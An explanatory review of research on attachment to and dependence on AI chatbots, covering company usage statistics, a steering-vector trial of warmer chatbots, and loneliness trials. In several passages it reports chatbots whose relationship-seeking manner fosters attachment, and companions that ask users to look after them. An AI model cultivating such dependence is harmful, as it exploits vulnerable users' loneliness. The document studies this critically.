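Anthropic argues in its *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) that its results don't come mainly from a few heavy users, since no category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user. But a random sample of a small share of conversations rarely includes the same person twice. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in a hundred, someone with 50 companionship chats in those two weeks would most likely appear once or not at all, so the low average is compatible with the concentration that OpenAI found.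 Anthropic did not analyse individual users over time, which it says makes emotional dependence difficult to study.

Anthropic's next study came closer to measuring dependence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They mainly studied whether Claude distorts people's beliefs, values or actions, but they also rated attachment and reliance because they expected both to make such distortion more likely. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. The table gives the approximate rates that Anthropic published.

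| Level | Attachment | Share of conversations | Reliance and dependency | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | Pleasant routines, but the user's self-worth stays independent | 1 in 150 | Habitual checking, or discomfort without the AI | 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | The AI substitutes for a relationship | 1 in 450 to 500 | Difficulty functioning without it | 1 in 450 to 500 |
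| Severe | The user's identity is bound up with the AI | 1 in 1,200 | Unable to function without it | 1 in 2,500 |

The severe level of attachment, illustrated by "I don't know who I am without you", is dependence if the user means it, but mild attachment is not. The reliance scale combines emotional and practical needs. Some users asked Claude about medical, legal and parenting decisions, and even whether to shower or eat first. They may have lost confidence in their own judgement without feeling any affection for Claude.

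In the 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment, users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. The great majority were attached to Claude itself rather than to a character they had invented, so people evidently don't need a companion persona to become attached. Among users with moderate or severe reliance, most had some human support with gaps in it, and about a quarter had support that had collapsed.

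Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time. That is good agreement for most purposes, but it would allow many errors at the severe level, which is much rarer than the moderate one. If Claude rated one in ten moderate cases of attachment as severe, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the cases it rated severe. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who opened a new chat every hour for reassurance but wrote nothing alarming in any of them.

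### Comparing the companies

We can't tell from OpenAI's 0.15% and Anthropic's 1 in 1,200 (about 0.08%) whether attachment is rarer on Claude, because OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted conversations. Suppose every Claude user had ten conversations a week. If each severe conversation came from a different person, about 0.8% of users would have had one that week. If severely attached users talked that way in all ten, the share would be about 0.08%. OpenAI's figure lies between the two, so Claude's rate could be higher or lower.

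The share of conversations that show attachment also depends on how much people use the assistant for other things. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, so if programmers doubled their use, the share would fall even if no one became less attached. The two products also have different users, and Claude is open only to adults.

Newer figures on requests for advice don't measure dependence either, since most people who ask for advice about a partner are presumably free to ignore it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026, users asked what they should do in their personal lives. Of those conversations, 12% were about relationships, or roughly 0.7% of the total. According to an internal OpenAI document leaked to The New York Times, users ask for life advice in about 15% of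 ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of these concern relationships and other interpersonal problems (reported in Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*). That is around 7% of the total, ten times the figure for Claude. ChatGPT's users may bring it more of their personal problems, but "life advice" may also be a broader category than Anthropic's.

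OpenAI also regularly updates its public statistics on ChatGPT use. The edition with data up to September 2026, *Signals individual data* (2026), sorts messages by topic and by whether the user is asking for something, having the chatbot do something, or expressing views or feelings. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether it loves them would presumably count as asking, so we can't tell from these categories whether attachment is becoming more common. Sharma and colleagues found that attachment and the other risk factors they tracked, taken together, rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in conversations that users had chosen to rate, and the rise may simply be due to more vulnerable people starting to give ratings.

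Even one company's figures are hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because it keeps revising its definitions and tools. A fall from 0.15% to 0.10%, for example, could mean that fewer people are attached or that the classifier has become stricter.

Anthropic has published the prompts for its classifiers, and OpenAI has published those from the 2025 log study. Independent researchers could run both sets on the same donated logs, compare the results with human coding, and find out how much of the difference comes from definitions. They can't check the published rates, because the conversations are private and the companies choose the samples and decide which results to release. An independent auditor with access to a random sample could estimate the error rates without publishing anyone's messages.

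The companies' data is also limited, since each company sees only how people use its own product. If a woman talks to a Character.AI boyfriend until two in the morning and asks ChatGPT for recipes, OpenAI would see only the recipe requests.

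## Does a chatbot that seeks a relationship cause attachment?

Company logs can show how many users seem attached to a chatbot, but not whether its manner caused the attachment, because people who want warmth may pick warm chatbots. Kirk and colleagues tested this directly in their randomised trial of warmer and cooler versions of one model. After four weeks, people with the warmer versions were somewhat sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but their psychological health was about the same as other participants'. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause some attachment, but much weaker evidence about dependence.

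### Setting the dose

Kirk and colleagues use "relationship-seeking" for chatbot behaviour that includes human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. It also includes steps towards a relationship, such as gradual self-disclosure and showing an interest in the user's life. If a user mentions a bad night's sleep, a chatbot low in relationship-seeking might list common causes of insomnia, while one high in it might reply that it knows the feeling and had been wondering how the user was.

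A system prompt can ask for either manner, but it is hard to write a prompt for exactly half as much warmth, and a user can sometimes talk the model out of its instructions. The team therefore used a steering vector, which is a direction added to the model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. At the 31st of the 80 layers in Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, the software changes the activations h as follows:

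h ← h + λv

Here v is the steering vector and λ is a multiplier that sets the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 the software adds the vector, which makes the model as warm and sociable as it gets in the trial, and at −1 it subtracts the vector, which makes the model formal and distant. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Below, "warm" versions are those with a positive dose and "cold" versions are those with a negative dose.

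This vector, v, was trained on thousands of example conversations written by language models. Each had one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it, and the training adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely. Lu and colleagues found their Assistant Axis differently, by subtracting one average from another.

Before the main trial, 297 people rated the model at different values of λ on scales such as cold to warm, robot-like to human-like, and tool to friend. These ratings rose roughly linearly with λ, while ratings of clarity and coherence hardly changed. Equal steps in λ therefore felt like roughly equal steps in warmth, which matters for interpreting the results because some of them don't follow a straight line.

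### A month of short conversations

For the main trial, the team recruited 2,028 British adults through Prolific, a platform where people take part in research for pay. The sample matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

Besides the dose, the researchers randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model received summaries of their earlier chats. Participants chose from a menu of 25 topics for their short weekday conversations. The personal topics covered health, careers and relationships. In the political conversations, the model argued for a policy, so the comparison group was debating with it rather than making small talk.

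Participants rated the model after each chat and answered questions about attachment on Fridays. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% finished the month. Dropout was similar across versions, so the groups stayed comparable.

A second study recruited 1,506 different people from the same pool and randomised them in the same way, but gave them only one session with the model. They answered a final survey about a month later.

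### Liking the chatbot

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but they can separate, as when a smoker craves cigarettes he no longer much enjoys. Kirk and colleagues suspected that relationship-seeking chatbots might also separate them. To measure liking, they asked people after each conversation to rate how engaging and likeable they found the model, on scales from 0 to 100.

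In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, a small drop of about 3 points out of 100 over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session. The researchers describe the change as habituation, meaning that the pleasure wears off with repetition, but slightly more than half of it came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time.

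Participants never found the warm versions more helpful. The average difference in helpfulness was 0.2 points and stayed about the same all month. Memory of earlier chats had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, although they noticed it. They rated how well the model seemed to remember them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without.

The shrinking difference is a problem for companies that train models on ratings of single conversations, because those ratings are collected when relationship-seeking is most appealing. After a month, the same people still preferred the warm versions, but by much less.

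### Sadness when the conversations ended

The main measure of attachment was separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". People with warm versions scored 6.04 points higher than people with cold ones. They also felt that the model understood them better. The table compares the effect of a warm manner with the effect of discussing personal matters, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

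| What participants reported | Warm versus cold versions | Personal versus political topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| The model is likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| The model is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
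| Reliance on the model | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |

The chatbot's manner mainly affected how people felt about it, while the topic mainly affected what they used it for. Discussing personal matters raised reliance three times as much as a warm manner did, and the gap in reliance between the two topic groups grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Part of this comes from how reliance was measured. One of the two questions was whether participants had used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice that week, and advice about sleep is easier to act on than an argument about British policy. The other was whether they wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, which is closer to emotional reliance.

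Sadness about the end of the week's conversations is an imperfect measure of attachment, or of wanting more conversations. People are often sad when something they enjoyed ends, and some might agree with the statement mostly out of goodwill towards a friendly chatbot. A more direct test would let people open the chatbot whenever they liked and count how often they came back, but the trial fixed the schedule.

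The average answers were also fairly neutral. Across all versions, average ratings for sadness, feeling understood and reliance were between 42 and 50, where 50 is the midpoint between strong disagreement and strong agreement. An extra 6 points moved the average answer from mild disagreement to roughly neutral. Some participants were much sadder than average, and the averages don't show whether the warm versions affected everyone slightly or a few people a lot.

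Separation distress rose over the month with every version, by an average of 1.9 points a week. The estimates imply a rise of about 2.5 points a week with the warmest version and 1.3 with the coldest. But most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. This timing is consistent with attachment, since people often notice a bond when it is about to end, but also with ordinary regret at the end of a study that 93% of participants said they had enjoyed.

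Participants' feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer versions, even as they became sadder about parting from the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues consider the decline important because partners in healthy human relationships usually come to feel closer even as the novelty wears off. On average over the month, people with warm versions still felt much better understood than people with cold ones.

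Warm versions also led people to see their chatbot more as a friend and less as a tool. Their ratings of how conscious AI assistants in general seemed were 11 points higher, and their ratings of whether AI really is conscious or has feelings were 5 points higher. Most participants still didn't believe that it is.

### The most effective dose

The warmest version was not the one that people liked most or became most attached to. Liking, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. To describe this dose-response curve, the researchers fitted an equation of the form

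y = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³

where y is the score and a is the score at the default dose. For most outcomes, b was positive and the other two coefficients were negative, so scores rose with the dose and then turned down. Suppose that b = 6, c = −3 and d = −3 (invented values). Compared with the default, scores at the five doses from coldest to warmest would be −6, −3.4, 0, +1.9 and 0.

The main result, 6.04 points of extra sadness, compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, which the team had deliberately made colder than a normal assistant. In the invented example, the warm versions score 0.9 points above the default on average and the cold versions 4.7 below it, so most of the gap comes from the cold versions. The trial shows that a chatbot's manner affects attachment, but a company that made an ordinary assistant warmer shouldn't expect 6 extra points of sadness among its users.

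The cause of the drop at λ = 1 is uncertain. Kirk and colleagues compare it to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human, and suggest that people recoil when a chatbot displays too much emotion or claims experiences it can't have had. The earlier ratings make it unlikely that the warmest version was less coherent. But the peak may be specific to Llama 3.1 70B, which was far smaller than the leading models even at the time of the trial in spring 2025. A more capable model might be very warm without putting people off. The peak could also lie anywhere between 0 and 1, since 0.5 was the only dose tested in that range.

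### Where commercial models fall on the scale

To see how this range compares with real products, the researchers gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored each reply for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points per release year, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 1.21.

The researchers also scored the steered Llama on these prompts, so they could convert the other models' scores into doses. The median model released in 2025 was equivalent to λ = 0.28, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.39. Kirk and colleagues describe such models as closest to the dose that had the most impact, but 0.28 is only slightly closer to that dose, 0.5, than to the ordinary Llama.

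The upward trend looks solid, but it's less clear what it means for users. The team took the prompts from the set it had built to test the steering vector, so many of them invited a model to be personal or asked how it would respond to a user. The scores therefore don't show how warm these models are when someone wants help with a practical task such as a spreadsheet. The team also collected a single reply to each prompt through a developer interface, whereas companion apps add their own personas and stored memories. The ratings stop at 2025, so they can't show whether newer models have continued the trend.

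### One session or twenty?

People chose to say goodbye to the model more often after a month of conversations (43.9%) than after a single session (28.0%), as we would expect if attachment builds up with exposure.

The goodbyes support the attachment findings less clearly than the questionnaires do. After a month, they were most common with a moderately warm model, as expected. But they were also common with the coldest one, so the average difference between warm and cold versions was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people were curious about how such a formal system would handle a farewell. This is plausible, since only 42% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt better afterwards, compared with 60% to 68% for the other versions. But if some people say goodbye out of curiosity, the number of goodbyes doesn't measure attachment alone.

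After a month, people with warm versions were about 6 points more inclined than people with cold ones to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in the future, on a scale from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this". In the single-session study, the version made no detectable difference. Warm versions also clearly strengthened the belief that AI is actually conscious after a month, but not after one session.

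The team didn't randomise people between the two studies, and someone who signs up for a month of daily conversations with an AI may already be more interested in it, or have more free time, than someone who signs up for one session. That could explain much of the difference in goodbyes, but less of the effect of warmth, because the team did randomise the versions within each study.

The two studies are also hard to compare because participants in the longer trial answered the question about future companionship on the day of their last conversation, while those in the other study answered it a month after their only one. A single session might have had an effect that faded within that month. To separate the effect of repeated conversations from that of a recent one, the researchers would have needed to ask the longer trial's participants again a month after it ended.

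People who reported more sadness at the end of the conversations also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship. The researchers see this as a sign of a possible cycle in which using a warm AI makes people want more of it. But both answers came from the same people, and someone who is generally enthusiastic about AI would score high on both. Their intentions also don't show what they went on to do.

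### Wanting more while liking less

Averages can hide people who come to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less, so Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each participant's liking for the chatbot, rated daily, and separation distress, rated weekly, rose or fell over time. Both rose for about 45% of participants and both fell for about 19%. About 13% liked the chatbot more but grew less sad about parting from it. The remaining 23% grew sadder about parting while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a warning sign of dependency.

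The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, so a tiny change counts as much as a large one, and everyone has to fall into one of the four groups. If both trends were decided by coin tosses, 25% of people would land in the warning group, so the 23% found there doesn't mean that 23% of people became dependent.

A slightly better benchmark uses the actual shares. Sadness rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 42%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 29% of participants would show both (0.68 × 0.42). The actual figure was lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

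The difference between the randomised groups is more informative, since noise should affect them all alike. The researchers compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, the closest thing in the trial to companion dialogue, to people who discussed politics with a cold one. They reported an odds ratio of 1.70 and a "number needed to harm" of 11. This second figure, a measure from epidemiology, means that one more person is harmed for every 11 exposed.

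Odds are the share of people who do something divided by the share who don't. If 28% of people say goodbye, the odds are 28 to 72, or 0.39. If 43.9% do, the odds are 43.9 to 56.1, or 0.78. The odds have doubled, but the percentage has risen by only a little over half. To see what an odds ratio of 1.70 means for participants, we need to know how common the warning pattern was in the comparison group, which we can work out from the two published figures.

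Let p₀ be the share of the comparison group with the pattern and p₁ the share of the companionship group. Then:

number needed to harm = 1 / (p₁ − p₀) = 11

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] = 1.70

The first equation gives a difference of 1/11, or about 9 percentage points. Rearranging the second gives p₁ = 1.7p₀ / (1 + 0.7p₀). Putting the two together leads to

7.7p₀² − 7p₀ + 1 = 0

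which has two solutions, 0.18 and 0.73. The second can't be right when only 23% of all participants showed the pattern. So about 18% of the comparison group showed it, and about 27% of the companionship group did.

Each group had roughly 400 people, so the difference amounts to about 36 people. With groups of this size, chance alone makes the number needed to harm quite uncertain, and a rough calculation puts it between 7 and 30. The first version of the paper, which Kirk and colleagues posted in December 2025, gave the number as 12, compared with 20 for a warm manner alone and 28 for personal topics alone.

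The people in the 18% had spent a month debating government policy with a chatbot designed to be cold, and it is hard to believe that nearly one in five participants was becoming dependent on it. Most of them probably had ordinary ups and downs in their ratings, plus some regret that the study was ending. The same must be true of many of the 27%.

The extra 9 points do seem to come from the warm manner and the personal topics. One less worrying explanation than dependency is that the warm versions started with much higher ratings, so they had further to fall as the novelty wore off. "Harm" here means only that someone showed the pattern, not that their life got worse. Whether such a pattern counts as addiction is disputed. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that did not find proof of true attachment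 or behavioural addiction.

### Paid participants and real users

The researchers paid people to take part, which makes the comparison between versions more reliable but the behaviour less realistic. Payment gave people a reason to continue even when they found the model dull, so few dropped out, and they stayed long enough to come to like the cold versions. Outside a study, someone who finds a chatbot cold in the first week will probably switch to another. A company therefore can't assume that its users would come to like a colder assistant.

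Payment also makes it harder to tell whether anyone wanted more conversations for their own sake. Outside the trial, people who like a chatbot less can use it less, and this may be how most of them avoid trouble. The trial could not observe this because participants talked to the model on the same schedule however they felt.

In other ways, the trial probably understates what can happen. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to at most three hours and twenty minutes, which a devoted user of a companion app might spend in one evening. Participants didn't choose their chatbot's character, and the researchers gave them weekly educational material and a way to stop any conversation and report harm. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, negative posts in a Reddit community for Character.AI users rose sharply when the service went down, and some users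 described symptoms of withdrawal. People who post about an outage are not typical users, but unlike the trial's participants, they had chosen their chatbots.

### No measurable gain in health

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Neither score differed detectably between the warm and cold versions. In the first version of the paper, the plausible range for emotional health ran from 0.10 standard deviations worse with the warm versions to 0.06 better, and for social health from 0.04 worse to 0.13 better. These narrow ranges make a large benefit or harm to the average participant unlikely, at least from a few hours of conversation.

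In the short term, the warm versions left people in a slightly more positive mood than the cold ones, by about 3 points out of 100, but the benefit faded over the month.

The topic of conversation seems to have mattered a little more. After a month, emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse in the personal group than in the political one. The difference was 0.09 in the first version of the paper, which combined the questionnaires differently. Because the effect changes by a third with the scoring method, it is not strong evidence.

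If the difference is real, it could mean that the personal conversations did harm or that the political ones did good. To find out which, Kirk and colleagues compared the month-long conversations with those in the single-session study. In the first version of the paper, people who had talked politics for a month had better emotional health than people who had done so once, by 0.16 standard deviations, while a month of personal conversations made no difference. The researchers therefore suggest that the personal conversations took up time that people could have spent on something better for them.

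This interpretation again depends on comparing the two studies. If people who signed up for the longer study were likely to improve over the month anyway, the political group did no better than expected and the personal conversations reduced people's improvement. People who spend ten minutes a day on their problems may also just become more aware of them, and a diary could have the same effect. The trial can't settle this because it had no group that wrote in a diary, talked to another person or did nothing.

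## Do companion chatbots relieve loneliness, and who is most at risk?

Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so their trial can't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot. Other researchers have compared chatbots with a human partner, a journal, word games or nothing. Their results suggest that talking to a companion chatbot makes people feel less lonely for a while, but that the relief usually doesn't build up over weeks. In the largest trial, people who talked to AI about personal matters for a month ended up lonelier than people who carried on as usual.

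### From fifteen minutes to a week

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues ran several short experiments in which people rated their loneliness after talking to a chatbot. According to the published version (2026), talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than any of the other activities compared.

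People in such an experiment can often guess what the researchers hope to find, and some will say they feel better just to be helpful. The team partly dealt with this by giving people different chatbots. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, and a helpful but unempathetic one had a small effect. Loneliness fell most after 15 minutes with a chatbot that was helpful, empathetic, friendly and upbeat. If politeness explained the whole result, people given the useless chatbot should also have reported some improvement, though a friendly chatbot makes the purpose of the study easier to guess.

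In another experiment, people talked to the friendly chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week and again felt less lonely. One participant found it "really amazing to have someone (or something, I guess) listen".

These experiments measured how lonely people felt at the time, which psychologists call state loneliness. Someone can feel less lonely after a chat each evening and still be as lonely at the end of the week as at the start. A short chat with a stranger is also a modest standard to match, since much of the value of human company comes from relationships that continue.

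### Texting a chatbot or a fellow student

In a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC), the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. One group texted a first-year student they didn't know. Another chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The third wrote one sentence in a journal.

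On day 15, only the students who had texted a person were clearly less lonely than before. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% for students who used the chatbot or kept a journal, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). The chatbot did help in the short term, since students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of warmth can't explain its result. Li suggests that reciprocity was missing. Students reciprocated more often with a person, and someone who talks to a chatbot receives support but has no chance to give any. However, the trial didn't vary reciprocity by itself, and a fellow student can also become a friend outside the app. If Li is right, companies might be tempted to build companions that ask to be looked after, as some already do. That would encourage dependence,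 and it is far from clear that comforting a program would make anyone feel they matter.

With about 100 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 0.4 standard deviations, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for students' initial loneliness. So it can't rule out that the chatbot had a small advantage over the journal.

### Three weeks with Replika

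In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing the New York Times word games. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and the 155 who finished did their assigned activity on an average of 6.6 days a week.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (satisfaction with friendships, family and community), or how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With only 78 and 77 people in the groups, the study could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations.

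On days 7 and 14, the Replika group did score about half a point higher than the word-game group on a five-point scale of "desire to socially connect", but the gap had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a stronger wish to connect with other people. But the three questions were whether participants wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to "right now", and did not specify from whom. Someone who felt more sociable would therefore give the same answers as someone whose chatbot had left them wanting more company.

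The researchers also looked at anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities such as feelings or consciousness to things that aren't human. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more human-like (a correlation of 0.40), and those who saw it as more human-like tended to report a larger effect on their relationships (0.52), which they mostly thought was good. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that anthropomorphism is a key mechanism by which chatbots affect people's social lives.

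This conclusion is stronger than the results support. People who saw Replika as human-like said it had helped their relationships, but their views of it were unrelated to their scores on the separate social health questionnaire. In the group that played word games, people who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported larger effects on their relationships, which suggests that some participants give high ratings to everything. The researchers could randomise only the activity, not how human it seemed to each person.

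Among people who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players had continued playing, while 22% of the Replika users had continued chatting. Only 6 of 65 Replika users were still chatting at the time of the survey. Replika evidently wasn't hard to give up for people who hadn't sought out a companion.

### A month of personal conversations in France

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) ran a far larger trial of adults in France. They asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual.

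The people who received this instruction became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they also spent less time with friends and family, and that the study included 12,365 people. Yet they rated their AI conversations as enjoyable and, on average, more pleasant than the control group rated theirs.

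Before the trial reported in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) published a plan with two pairs of competing predictions. Talking to AI could help people work through their worries or encourage them to ruminate, going over a problem repeatedly without resolving it. It could also give people the confidence to see others or take the place of seeing them. The results fit the pessimistic prediction in each pair, but they don't show whether feeling low led people to see friends less or the reverse.

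The result need not contradict the two smaller trials. Fréget and colleagues calculated that with 8,000 people completing the study, they could reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Either of the smaller trials would almost certainly have missed an effect that small. Because the French trial could detect such small differences, a clear result in it isn't necessarily a large effect.

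It is also uncertain how much of the effect came from the AI, because the control group had no new daily task. Some of it may have come from spending time each day on one's feelings, goals and concerns. Participants could use any tool, including ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT, and the researchers never saw the conversations. Many participants presumably wouldn't have chosen to confide in AI, and people who choose a companion because they enjoy it might do better.

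The trial is still the best evidence against offering AI conversation to the general public as a remedy for loneliness. It was large and randomized, and it counted dinners eaten alone, which is less open to interpretation than asking people to rate a feeling.

### A year of surveys

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months, leaving them to use chatbots as they liked. PsyPost reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

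The researchers measured loneliness in two ways and got different results. One measure was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others over the past four months. On this measure, people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated afterwards.

The other measure was a broader set of questions about social connection. Here too, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict becoming less connected later.

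In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn explains that the two measures capture things that change at different speeds. Emotional isolation is a feeling that can vary from month to month, while social connection is closer to a stable view of oneself. For example, a man who spends most winter evenings talking to a chatbot may feel more cut off by spring, but if he still has the same brother, colleagues and old schoolfriends, he may describe himself as someone with people around him.

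This explanation is plausible, but there is also a statistical one. When a score hardly changes over a year, there is little change to predict, so a small effect is harder to find. The second result therefore doesn't show that chatbots don't harm social connection. The first result is also uncertain. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and testing more measures and directions makes it more likely that at least one link will appear by chance. Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as moving house or a breakup, but gradually becoming depressed could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

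### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied what people posted on Reddit before and after they began discussing Replika. They found users who wrote phrases such as "my Replika" and collected all their Reddit posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika community. They then used software trained on posts from support communities to estimate how many of the posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

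The researchers matched 1,984 Replika users with people who had posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who had posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had posted about films or cute animals but not AI. They matched people on how often they posted, the words they used and how distressed their earlier posts sounded. Expressions of loneliness and suicidal thoughts in Replika users' posts increased relative to all three groups. Signs of depression also increased relative to the ChatGPT group and the group that had not posted about AI, but only one of the researchers' two methods of analysis showed an increase relative to the voice-assistant group.

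The table shows the average change in each group. The figures seem to be proportional changes, so that 0.12 is a rise of 12%.

| Posts expressing | Replika users | ChatGPT and similar | Voice assistants | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | +0.03 | −0.43 | −0.47 | −0.30 |
| Depression | +0.08 | +0.03 | +0.18 | −0.04 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +0.12 | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.17 |

On these figures, Replika users hardly sounded lonelier than before. The gap opened mainly because the comparison groups came to sound much less lonely. Replika might have kept its users from recovering too, but the matching could also have produced some of the gap. A film fan who sounds as lonely as a typical Replika user may be having an unusually bad year, and the next is then likely to be better. If Replika users are generally lonelier, they wouldn't improve in the same way. The researchers checked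 that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The posts are also an imperfect measure of loneliness, because they include posts in the Replika communities. Someone who writes there that their Replika comforts them when they feel alone could count as lonelier just because they joined the discussion. A person's first post may also come long after their first conversation with Replika, perhaps because something has gone wrong.

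The team also interviewed 18 users of companion apps. One man whose girlfriend had died made a celebrity character on Character.AI his new girlfriend because the character's positive outlook reminded him of the woman he had lost. Talayeh Aledavood of the Aalto team says in *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, that people stop reaching out over time. The Reddit data don't clearly support this. Replika users replied to others a little less than two of the comparison groups did, but no less than people who hadn't posted about AI. The Replika users' language also became more focused on relationships, though some of those relationships may have been with chatbots.

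### How relief can fail to add up

In several of these studies, people felt comforted but got no lasting benefit. The UBC students felt better after talking to Sam but were no less lonely after two weeks, and the French participants enjoyed their conversations, which seem to have left them lonelier.

Part of the explanation is how long the relief lasts. Suppose a woman's loneliness is 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, and a chat every evening lowers it to 40 for two hours before it returns to 50. Researchers who ask her before and after each chat will find a 10-point drop every day. But averaged over 16 waking hours, the drop is only 1.25 points, which would barely change her answers to a questionnaire about how often she has lacked companionship lately.

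The questionnaires also measure different things. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 people who talked to AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated it as a useful object to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt more cared for, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. Someone who feels cared for by a chatbot may still have nobody to give them practical help, such as a ride home from hospital.

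Neither point explains why anyone would become lonelier. To make someone lonelier, a chatbot would have to replace something better, keep their attention on their troubles or dull their wish for company. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace meals. The extra dinners eaten alone in the French trial fit with replacement. The Replika trial found no sign that a chatbot dulls the wish for company, since Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did during the first two weeks.

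### Lonely people

Researchers know much more about which people are more likely to turn to a chatbot for comfort than about which people are more likely to end up worse off as a result.

Lonely people seem more likely to turn to chatbots. A French national survey (CRÉDOC, 2026) found that 23% of people under 40 used AI as a source of psychological support, a friend or a lover, and that such relationships were more common among people who were lonely or in distress. A single survey can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, but Folk and Dunn found that loneliness preceded greater use on both of their measures.

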